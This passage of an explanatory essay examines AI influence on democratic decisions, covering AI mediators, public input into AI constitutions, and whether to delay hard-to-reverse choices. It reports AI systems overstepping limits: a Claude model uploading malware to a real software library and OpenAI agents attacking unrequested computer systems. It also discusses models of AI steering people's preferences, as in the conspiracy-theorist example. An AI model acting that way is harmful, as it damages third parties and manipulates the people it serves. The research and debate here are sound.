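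Some people may object to losing the human contact itself. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the relationships between people in a deliberation. The Habermas Machine's private procedure makes it easier to state an unpopular view, but it also means that Ruth never meets, in person, a caseworker who is about to lose her job.

### Whether the remedy is another source of influence

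The obvious objection is that an AI mediator brings back the problem it was supposed to solve. Residents who formed their views with chatbots would pass those views through another language model, possibly from the same company, and the council would treat the result as the town's opinion.

Evidence suggests that AI mediation can tilt opinion. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a social network amplifies a bias in how AI conveys people's messages. For example, if an AI makes each post slightly more favourable to the agents, readers' views shift a little, and their own posts then pass through the same AI. The researchers also audited a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain users' posts. Its explanations of posts about abortion leaned towards the pro-life side, and the researchers traced this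 to one part of the instructions X had given Grok.

The developers of the Habermas Machine looked for a similar problem. In 2023 they held a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to mirror the British population, discussed nine questions in small groups. On several questions, opinion moved in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Good arguments could have caused this, but the model could also have influenced the groups in the same way.

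Tessler and colleagues tested for bias by checking whether groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it more than the members' own opinions did. They found no significant relationship. This is reassuring about slants that varied between groups, but the test could miss a slant that affected every group equally, the kind that would matter most in a referendum. It also measured which side a statement favoured, so it might not detect an omission, such as every draft leaving out the right of appeal.

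Defenders can reply that someone has to summarise what residents think, and people are biased too. Outside judges in the 2024 experiments thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to reflect the writer's own opinion. A machine with a small slant might be better than a council official who wants the agents. Researchers could also measure its slant by testing it repeatedly, as they can with a chatbot.

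They can do that only if the system is open. The council could publish the mediator's instructions, drafts and predicted rankings, and use a model that the caseworkers' union can download and run for itself. In the Grok audit, the researchers could say which part of the instructions caused the lean because they knew what the instructions were. Bertelsmann Stiftung lists dependence on closed commercial systems among the main risks of AI in public participation. But a full check would also require residents' original comments, and some people write frankly only in private.

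Using several rival models would help with biases that differ between companies. Models from three developers could each contribute drafts to the same vote, so that no single company's model wrote all the options. This would not remove a slant that all three share, perhaps because they learned from similar texts. If the town's residents choose their own models as AI representatives, some residents will have more influence than others, as in the DeepMind simulations, but if everyone gets the same model, any slant it has will affect them all.

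The most important safeguard may be participants' power to reject what the machine writes. In the Habermas Machine, people rank the drafts, so a blatantly slanted one should lose. But they can rank only the drafts the model offers, and if those omit the right of appeal, criticism can restore it only if somebody in the group knows about it. In two thirds of the discussions, participants said the final group statement expressed their view better than their own original paragraph. Perhaps they had learned something, or perhaps a fluent text had replaced what they thought, as it partly did in Ruth's comment to the council. Residents could be allowed to submit their own drafts, attach a dissent or refuse to endorse any statement.

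Rejection is harder with an AI representative, because its owner is absent while it argues. Ruth could insist on reading the discussion before her agent's vote counted. That might take half an hour for one referendum, but with hundreds of questions on the ballot she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save.

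## The case for public control over how AI systems behave

Whether Ruth questions a chatbot herself or sends an AI representative to argue for her, a company has decided how that system should behave, including whether it may recommend a vote and when it should mention a drawback she hasn't asked about. Some reformers would leave the referendum as it is and let the public make those choices. Chatbots would still influence voters, but under rules that voters had set and could change.

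Several companies already publish rules for how their AI systems should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution" for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft followed with a code of conduct in September. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's document, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the reviewers, noted that Anthropic does not claim the document is a constitution in the law-school sense of "flowing from the governed".

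The caseworker has the best claim to a say, because the caseworker's job depends on what other people's chatbots tell them. Ruth can switch to Claude if she dislikes ChatGPT's answers. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) would leave most choices about AI to individual users. They see a stronger moral case for a democratic process when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify holding one. On these criteria, Ruth should choose her chatbot's tone of voice herself, but the public should arguably have a say in how it treats a ballot measure.

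### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write the principles used to train an AI model. They built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. Those choices guide the model's further training, so whoever writes the principles has considerable influence over how it behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the results.

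A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants then voted on short statements in a version of Polis. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. After voting on thirty statements, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could report a crime,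 so the same decision today would keep participants from voting on a real political question.

To choose among the 275 statements, the software sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72. If everyone in the first group agrees but only half of the second does, the score is 0.50, however large the first group is. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. Multiplying the shares gives the smaller group something close to a veto, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The method doesn't give the same protection to a minority scattered across both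 groups.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard model) and school mathematics. On a test of social bias, the public model did better in all nine categories. People who compared the two models found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

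The political results matter most for Ruth's town. The public model more often declined to give opinions on political questions, probably because so many of its principles called for impartiality. A model like that might have refused to tell Pete how to vote. But when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

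The participants' constitution called for answers that are concise and reflect all sides, but nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict. In a short answer about AI caseworkers, the model would have to decide whether to mention the right of appeal, which is the sort of decision the public was supposed to control.

The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. At the event that Harvard Gazette covered, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded that Claude does not always follow its current constitution. In one case, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. The public can control a chatbot through its constitution only to the extent that the chatbot follows it.

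### What developers have done since

The two models were for research. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one clause of the public's constitution to train a model it released.

OpenAI began with a grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid outside teams to develop ways of consulting the public. Its own largest effort, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), later surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between five and twenty prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in areas such as political content, sexual material and criticism of conspiracy theories.

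Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to its higher-ranking rules, particularly those that apply across its whole platform.

Meta has used Fishkin's method, deliberative polling. Its forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on AI agents for 503 people in the United States and India. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were not among the six. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to these uses if a person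 had to approve the agent's final action. Ruth's neighbours might want a person to approve benefit decisions too.

### How much power the public gets

"Democratic" can describe anything from a suggestion box to a binding vote. Ovadya and colleagues propose six Democracy Levels to distinguish these uses, modelling them on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their running example is a company's rules on persuasion by AI.

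| Level | What the public process does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Write the rules alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | Interpret the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes rules that take effect by default | Amend or veto them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Writes binding rules | Decide when to consult the public, and set aside rules that prove unworkable |
| 4 | Writes binding rules whenever a set event occurs, such as a plan to release a new model | Choose those events in advance |
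| 5 | Also decides when and how the public will decide | Act within a system of checks and balances |

They place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1, and OpenAI's survey seems to belong there too. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings bind the company. But its members are not a representative sample of users, so a process can have a lot of power without being very democratic. And if participants are badly informed or easy to manipulate, making their decision binding makes any resulting error harder to correct.

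### Treating development as a series of votes

A constitution comes late in a model's development, after the company has decided what the system is for and what data to train it on. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public has a legitimate interest in these earlier choices too. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, to match each stage of development with a type of vote.

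In the first stage, people decide whether anyone should build the system for a given purpose. They might approve it on conditions, such as a maximum error rate for AI caseworkers. If five residents propose limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, the town could take the middle figure, 3%. The resident who wants 10% can't raise the result by asking for 50%, so she has little reason to exaggerate.

Choosing a constitution for an AI system is like electing a committee, with principles as the candidates. Bachmann and colleagues criticise Collective Constitutional AI for offering no formal guarantee of fairness. One possible guarantee is proportionality, under which a fifth of the voters could determine about a fifth of the principles. That would help a minority whose concerns the rest of the public doesn't share. It might also produce contradictory principles, which would leave more decisions to the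 model.

The choice of voting method can decide the result. Suppose 100 residents are choosing among three ways a chatbot could answer questions about a local referendum. Under "facts only", it describes the measure without arguments. Under "both sides", it adds the best arguments for and against. Under "recommend", it tells users which way to vote if they ask.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
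|---|---|---|---|
| 45 residents | Facts only | Both sides | Recommend |
| 35 residents | Recommend | Both sides | Facts only |
| 20 residents | Both sides | Recommend | Facts only |

If only first choices count, "facts only" wins with 45 votes. If each first choice earns two points and each second choice one, "both sides" wins with 45 + 35 + 40 = 120 points, while the other two get 90 each. In a run-off between the two options with the most first choices, "recommend" beats "facts only" by 55 to 45.

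A good argument for the "both sides" rule is that it would beat either rival in a head-to-head vote. But a company that could guess how people would rank the rules could choose the voting method that produced the rule it wanted. Bachmann and colleagues think the public should also decide which method to use, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. That council would need its own voting method, so the practical safeguard is to fix and publish the method before anyone has seen the rankings.

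Their paper is a conceptual framework that they have not tried on a real system, but they do suggest how to audit one. For example, researchers could count how often people get a worse result by stating their preferences than they would have by staying silent.

### A citizens' council backed by federal contracts

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using federal purchasing to give the public's choice some force. A representative council of 100 Americans, drawn by lottery, would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions, and the federal government would buy only models trained to follow one of them. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

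Tying the rules to government contracts avoids a legal difficulty. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A government has more freedom to decide what it buys, although courts might still object if it used that freedom to control what chatbots tell the public.

The council would have more power than any of the company forums, because a developer that rejected its choices would lose federal business. But the developer could still sell different models to everyone else, so Ruth's chatbot might not change. Frazier expects many large firms and other users to prefer models that meet the federal standard, which would extend the council's influence beyond government.

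### Who picks the options and the briefing materials

Frazier's council would choose among constitutions drafted by others, since a hundred newcomers could hardly be expected to write 84 pages of workable rules. The drafts would come from AI companies, a few research organisations and universities, and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Suppose no draft required a chatbot to disclose, when asked about AI caseworkers, that its developer sells AI agents. The companies would have little reason to propose such a rule, and the first council could not add it. A petition might fill the gap, but only if someone noticed it and could organise a national campaign.

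AI experts in government and industry would compile the course materials. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, would probably vet them and would also assess the draft constitutions. The companies would help to train the people who set their rules, and an administration that wanted friendlier political answers would have an agency close to the process. The forum on AI agents handled this better, because academics and civil society groups checked its briefing materials. Frazier's council could go further and give unions and critics of the industry a formal right to add their own materials.

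Whoever writes the questions also has power over the feedback. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, one on how people should use agents and one on where users see the most value in them. A participant who thought no council should replace its caseworkers with agents could say so in answer to the first, but the second assumes that agents are valuable. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey and generated the answers that people ranked, and it acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. Collective Constitutional AI was more open, since participants could write their own statements. Huang and colleagues doubt that their 21 example statements made much difference among 275.

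### Whether companies have to listen

A company can consult the public and then do what it had already planned. So far, public input has changed little. Only one clause of the public constitution is known to have been used in a released model, and OpenAI's staff decided which of the public's preferences to accept. Rose (2026), who supports public input and helped build Meta's programme, says in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that it was easy to keep many early projects away from the decisions that mattered.

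OpenAI's figure of 80% agreement does not resolve this objection, because a company whose rules already suit most people would find that most people agree with them even if it never listened to anyone. The disagreements are the informative cases, and OpenAI kept the final decision in those.

OpenAI had a serious reason for doing so. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who likes a chatbot's persuasive letter may not have imagined a campaign sending a different letter to each of 20,000 voters. OpenAI's reviewers considered such risks, but they could also have explained them to participants and asked again. OpenAI acknowledges that it never checked its final proposals with the participants.

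Proponents reply that companies should commit themselves in advance. Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's project could have reached level 2 if the company had published its grounds for rejecting principles before it consulted anyone. It could still have rejected principles, but outsiders could have checked its reasons against its own criteria. The researchers add that sharing power may harm a company less than new regulation or a loss of public trust. Rose similarly argues that public anger about AI has become a commercial risk.

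That may persuade companies to hold more forums, but a company that mainly wants a better reputation can get much of that benefit just by announcing one. Frazier's contracts are a stronger reply because they penalize companies for ignoring the result.

### Whether the public would repeat what AI taught it

The second objection would apply even if companies obeyed every vote. If chatbots have already shaped what people value, a public vote on how chatbots should behave may reflect the developers' own values. Wihbey worries that AI would end up aligned with itself in this way.

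Chatbots' influence on public opinion probably wasn't a large problem in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. By the time of OpenAI's survey, many people had been using chatbots for much longer. Their agreement with the Model Spec may mean that OpenAI had written sensible rules, or that ChatGPT's behavior had come to seem normal. The survey can't separate these explanations. Comparing heavy users with people who rarely use chatbots would help a little, although the two groups differ in other ways.

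Defenders of public control can point out that citizens learn to value elections partly at school, yet few people conclude that this makes them unfit to vote on education. Voters can replace the officials who run the schools but have no similar power over a chatbot's developer, which is a reason to give them some. Leaving the rules to the company wouldn't keep AI from influencing the decision either, because its employees probably use chatbots more than most people do.

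The council could also make the present rules seem less inevitable. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of how models behave. Their own two models, which differ only in their constitutions, would suit this well. Pete could ask both about the benefits office, see that one gives him a recommendation and the other gives him arguments, and realise that somebody had chosen between these ways of answering. The lottery could reserve some seats for people who don't use chatbots.

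Frazier's two-year terms would let each council undo its predecessor's choices. But new members may have spent the previous two years using chatbots that follow those choices, so a vote to renew the choices could be partly a result of them. Using three constitutions at once would help if they differed enough for members to arrive with different habits.

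## The case for holding back choices that are hard to reverse

Like the members of Frazier's council, a country that adopts AI widely may get used to what it has chosen. Its decision would then be a self-ratifying choice, one that people later approve of whichever option they took. Some reformers conclude that, even if no one manipulates anyone, a public should delay, stage or limit any such choice that it could not later undo.

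### One decision and three publics

Suppose a country must decide whether AI agents should handle most claims and applications in its public services. In this invented example, 45% of citizens now favour wide deployment and 55% would restrict it. Five years later, 60% will approve of deployment if the government chose it, and 62% will approve of restriction if it chose that instead. For simplicity, everyone who does not support one option supports the other.

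| Public | For deployment | For restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 45% | 55% |
| Five years after deployment | 60% | 40% |
| Five years after restriction | 38% | 62% |

The 60% who would approve of deployment and the 62% who would approve of restriction add up to 122%, so at least 22% of citizens would approve of either outcome. In the simplest case, 38% favour deployment whatever happens, 40% favour restriction whatever happens, and the other 22% come to approve of whatever the country did, which gives either outcome its majority.

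If only present views count, the country restricts the agents, because 55% of citizens favour restriction. There is good reason to count their views, since today's citizens are making the decision, but they have never lived with the agents. The 55% includes 15 percentage points who would change their minds after deployment.

If only the views people hold after the decision count, both options pass. One could compare the approval rates and choose restriction by 62 to 60, but the gap may only show that people adapt to restriction more easily. A government could also raise approval of its own choice by running an advertising campaign, or by closing the old offices so that people forget them.

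A more cautious rule would require an option to have a majority in all three publics. Neither option does, so the country would carry on as before. That means restriction if human caseworkers still handle claims, but deployment if agencies installed the agents while parliament was debating. A weaker rule would require a majority only in today's public and in the public that would live with the option. Restriction passes under this rule, with 55% now and 62% later, but only because of today's majority. If 51% favoured deployment today, deployment would pass instead.

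None of these rules is neutral, because each decides in advance whose preferences count. It would help to know why the 22% change their minds, which the approval rate doesn't show. If they learn that the agents make few mistakes, their later view deserves more weight than if they have forgotten what a caseworker did.

### Choosing for people who will have changed

Philosophers have studied this problem mostly in individual lives. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have known without having it and changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, argue that such experiences limit collective as well as individual planning.

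Critics of Paul reply that people can learn a lot in advance, for instance by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Ruth's town could likewise ask a neighbouring town that already uses AI caseworkers. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss has pointed out that other people's reports can guide us only if we resemble those people in the relevant ways, and we may not know whether we do. The experience of a town where most claims are simple may be a poor guide for a town where they aren't.

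A popular test in law and policy is to ask people afterwards whether an intervention made them better off, "as judged by themselves". Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed it for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) now accept that the test gives no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. The 60% and the 62% are an example.

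Even asking people which option they prefer both before and after a change can fail to catch a bad choice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) gives an example in *Nudging for changing selves*. A man values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If he becomes a parent, he will value that life at 12 and the child-free life at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, yet it takes him from a life he valued at 120 to one he values at 12. A country could make the same mistake with AI agents. Citizens might want them beforehand and refuse to give them up afterwards, while thinking much less of public services than they used to. A poll that asked only which option they preferred would miss the decline.

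Pettigrew would have the man treat his present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their values. His present self values parenthood at 128, and his future self would value it at 12. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying child-free scores 120, so by this method he should not have a child. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man slightly prefers to stay child-free, by 12 to 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 and staying child-free scores 12, so he should become a parent although he doesn't want to.

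The second result is a problem for anyone worried about AI influence. The present self would need about 97% of the weight to win, so strong enough enthusiasm afterwards can outweigh almost any reluctance beforehand. A technology that people came to adore would easily pass this test, whatever had caused them to adore it. Pettigrew allows a person to ignore a future self whose values are morally abhorrent, but otherwise leaves much freedom in setting the weights.

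Paul objects that his method treats a person's future self like a stranger, and that it requires comparing how strongly different selves value things. The first objection matters less for a country, where voters already decide for other people, including some who are not yet born. The second matters at least as much for a country as for a person, because nobody has a scale for comparing today's reluctance with enthusiasm five years from now. Today's voters or officials would presumably also have to set the weights, and they are hardly impartial between themselves and the future.

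### A model of AI systems that change preferences

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put the problem into mathematics. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule for scoring what happens, and assume that the rule stays fixed. In this model it can change. The world is in a state s, and the person is in a cognitive state θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes an action a, it affects both:

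P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person moves to θ′. Her score for the event is R(θ, s, a, s′), so the same event can score well under one θ and badly under another.

In one example, the system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. He doesn't want this now, and would score the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he would score each further exposure at +100. The system's best action depends on which version of Bob does the scoring. In the table, θ₀ is his cognitive state at the start, θₜ is his state at step t, and θ_H is his state at the end.

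| Preferences that count | Score added up over all steps | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | R(θ₀, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | Never shows Bob the content |
| Current at each step | R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | Converts him, if there are at least three steps |
| Final | R(θ_H, sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | Converts him, even if there is only one step |

Whether counting initial preferences is safe here depends on what Bob believes at the start. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and it would convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

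They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that the person could come to have. They also define a cautious standard, unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if, for every such θ,

EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, doing nothing)

where EU is the expected total score. In other words, no version of the person would rather that the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. The paper compares eight objectives, and each of them either encourages influence that people might not want or is so cautious that it often recommends inaction.

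One of the eight uses the preferences people would have had without the AI system. This is close to asking what the public would think if it had never used a chatbot. But it excludes even influence that improves people's judgement, and it requires knowing how opinion would have developed without the system, which we can't observe.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Bob's numbers could also describe a reluctant pupil whose teacher gets him to love reading, and most people would approve of that. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show how reasonable-looking rules can fail, not how often real AI systems change what people want. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be adapted to the preferences of a whole society, but they have not done so.

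### Why keeping a way back is worth something

If no rule can settle whose preferences should count, a public can at least avoid committing permanently to one set. Supporters of holding back would therefore protect the public's ability to reconsider. In Ruth's town that means keeping some trained caseworkers, their records and a contract that the council can end. It also means making sure some residents still know what it is like to deal with a caseworker, because residents who have never dealt with one will rarely ask to have caseworkers back.

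Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI caseworkers would work well, bringing the town a net benefit of 10 a year if they do and a net loss of 10 a year if they don't. The council can sign a fifteen-year contract with no way out, or wait a year to see how they perform elsewhere and sign for the remaining fourteen only if they do well. It could also sign now with the right to leave free of charge after a year.

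| Decision | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Sign now with no way out | 15 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) = 30 |
| Wait a year, then sign only if the agents work well | 14 × 0.6 × 10 = 84 |
| Sign now, leave after a year if they don't | 2 + 84 = 86 |

Waiting is much better than a contract with no exit, but a contract with an exit is slightly better than waiting. This is a case for reversibility, and for delay only where the council can't get reversibility any other way. If the chance of failure is below about 6%, even the contract with no exit is better than waiting a year.

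But the calculation assumes that a year's experience will show whether the agents work well without changing the standard for judging them. In a self-ratifying choice, the experience may change that standard. The council could guard against this by publishing its criteria first, such as the share of wrong refusals and the number of applicants who give up. Residents could still change the criteria later, but they would have to do it openly.

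### Sunset clauses, stages and other instruments

A sunset clause makes a law or contract expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Supporters of the town's AI caseworkers would then have to win the argument again after, say, three years. But renewal can become a habit. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of them permanent in 2006. A sunset clause also works only if the town can return to the old system. If the town has dismissed all forty caseworkers, letting the contract expire would leave nobody to process claims, and the council would have to renew it.

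With staged deployment, the agents might start with routine claims or in a few districts. If the council draws those districts by lot, it can compare people who live with the agents and people who don't. That is the closest anyone can get to polling both of the later publics in the example. Stockholm did something similar from January to July 2006, when it tried charging drivers to enter the city. It then stopped the charge and held a referendum in September, so residents had recent experience of both options when they voted. Most had opposed the charge before the trial, but a narrow majority voted to keep it.

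A series of stages can also lead people to an outcome they never chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about love, which can transform a person through many small steps that wouldn't be transformative on their own. Each stage of an AI programme might likewise make the next one seem normal. The council would need to vote separately before each stage, with ending the programme as a real option.

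A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, for example 60% of the votes. With that threshold, the three-point shift that decided the vote in Ruth's town would not have mattered. But the same shift could still carry a vote from 58% to 61%, so the rule only changes the point at which AI influence is decisive. A simple majority should still be enough to reverse the decision, because requiring 60% for that too would make a mistake harder to correct.

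Another method is to hold the same vote twice, some time apart. Sweden's parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes. For a self-ratifying choice, both votes must come before the step that is hard to undo. In the example, a second vote before deployment would probably fail again, with about 45% support, while one held five years after deployment would pass with 60%.

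Constitutional rights go further and take some options away from ordinary majorities. A constitutional right to have a person review any refusal of benefits would survive a change in public opinion, unless the change was large enough to amend the constitution. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit an estate and fears that wealth will change his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke. A constitution similarly binds a country to its earlier decisions. It has the same weakness as counting Bob's initial preferences, because it makes later citizens live by the values of earlier ones, even if the later ones have learned something.

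### A ban until the public agrees, or a slower pace

The best-known demand to hold back is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence at least until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. The statement's signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, later reported over 50,000 signatures.

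The two conditions are separate, so the public could still refuse a superintelligence that every scientist agreed would be safe. This fits the reasoning about self-ratifying choices, because even a safe technology can change what people value.

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He said most of the time gained would go to safety research, but that it would also allow public deliberation.

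By November, Amodei (2026) was more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the September proposal. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His version would partly address self-ratification, because people don't get used to products they can't buy. It would do less to prevent a company from losing control of a system in its own laboratory. The Statement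 addresses that danger by prohibiting development itself.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to exclude China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If the companies set the pace, they would also decide how long the public has to deliberate.

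### How to measure buy-in that AI may have helped produce

The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 51% support in one poll or two thirds in several, in the United States or worldwide. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post, cites polling in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Suppose a poll in 2031 finds 64% in favour of going ahead. By then, most of those people might have spent years asking chatbots about everything, including AI. Experiments are needed to establish whether using AI makes people more favourable towards it, but a test of buy-in has to allow for the possibility.

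A government could fix the poll question, the level of support required and the polling dates before the campaign starts, so that nobody can pick the most convenient poll. It could set the required level high enough to allow for AI influence. If researchers estimated that chatbots had raised support by five points, 64% support would have been 59% without them, but 53% would have been 48%, short of a majority. The estimate would be uncertain, especially for influence that had built up over years.

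Researchers could also pay a random group of people to avoid chatbots for a month before the survey and compare their answers with everyone else's. This would be fairer than comparing users with non-users, but it would detect only influence that wears off within a month. It couldn't show what the public would think if chatbots had never existed.

A better sign of buy-in might be how people's support changes when they have more information and more options. The survey could tell respondents who would lose from the decision and offer an option between a ban and full development. If support fell from 64% to 40%, the original 64% would have reflected the narrow choice of options more than a settled wish. A citizens' assembly could test the reasons behind the answers. None of this would prove that AI hadn't influenced people's support, but Omar's case suggested that influence through accurate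 arguments is no reason to discount that support.

The same checks should apply to opposition to superintelligence. A campaign could use AI to frighten people about it, and after ten years of prohibition, many might oppose it mainly because they had never known anything else. The Statement requires buy-in to lift the ban but not to keep it.

### What holding back costs

Delay harms people too, and for some of them it is as irreversible as any release could be. While Ruth's town puts off using the agents, applicants keep waiting weeks for their money. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

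A supporter of holding back can accept this and weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistake. In the town's example, a contract the town could leave was better than waiting, because residents got the benefits at once. Where no such contract is possible, a deadline at least limits the harm from delay. A council that postpones a decision for a year, with a list of what it needs to find out, has a better case than one that postpones it until everyone feels ready.

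Holding back also favours whoever benefits from present arrangements. Restriction is self-ratifying too, and in the example it had even higher approval afterwards than deployment did. Supporters can answer that a country that restricts AI agents this year can still deploy them next year, while one that closes its offices may not be able to reopen them. This difference is real, but it applies more to practical arrangements than to opinions. If restriction leads people to stop wanting the agents, the country could still deploy them but would no longer choose to. A sunset clause on the restriction would help, since its supporters would have to defend it again.

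The asymmetry can also disappear when other countries don't wait. If a rival builds a far more capable AI first, the country that held back may find its choice no longer matters much. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would combine pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. An international agreement would answer this objection better than one country's restraint, if the parties could verify compliance. The objection hardly applies to Ruth's town, which loses nothing to foreign rivals by testing its caseworkers for another year.

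Someone must also decide which choices count as hard to reverse. Almost every policy has some lasting effect, so a council that wanted to block one could call it irreversible, and a council that wanted to push it through could call it reversible because the contract expires. Clear criteria would make this harder. An independent auditor could estimate how long it would take to restore the old service and what it would cost, and a small assembly could decide whether that was too much. For a fifteen-year contract, the council would have to explain who would process claims in year sixteen, when the dismissed caseworkers would have been out of the job for fifteen years.

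## How far chatbots move political opinions

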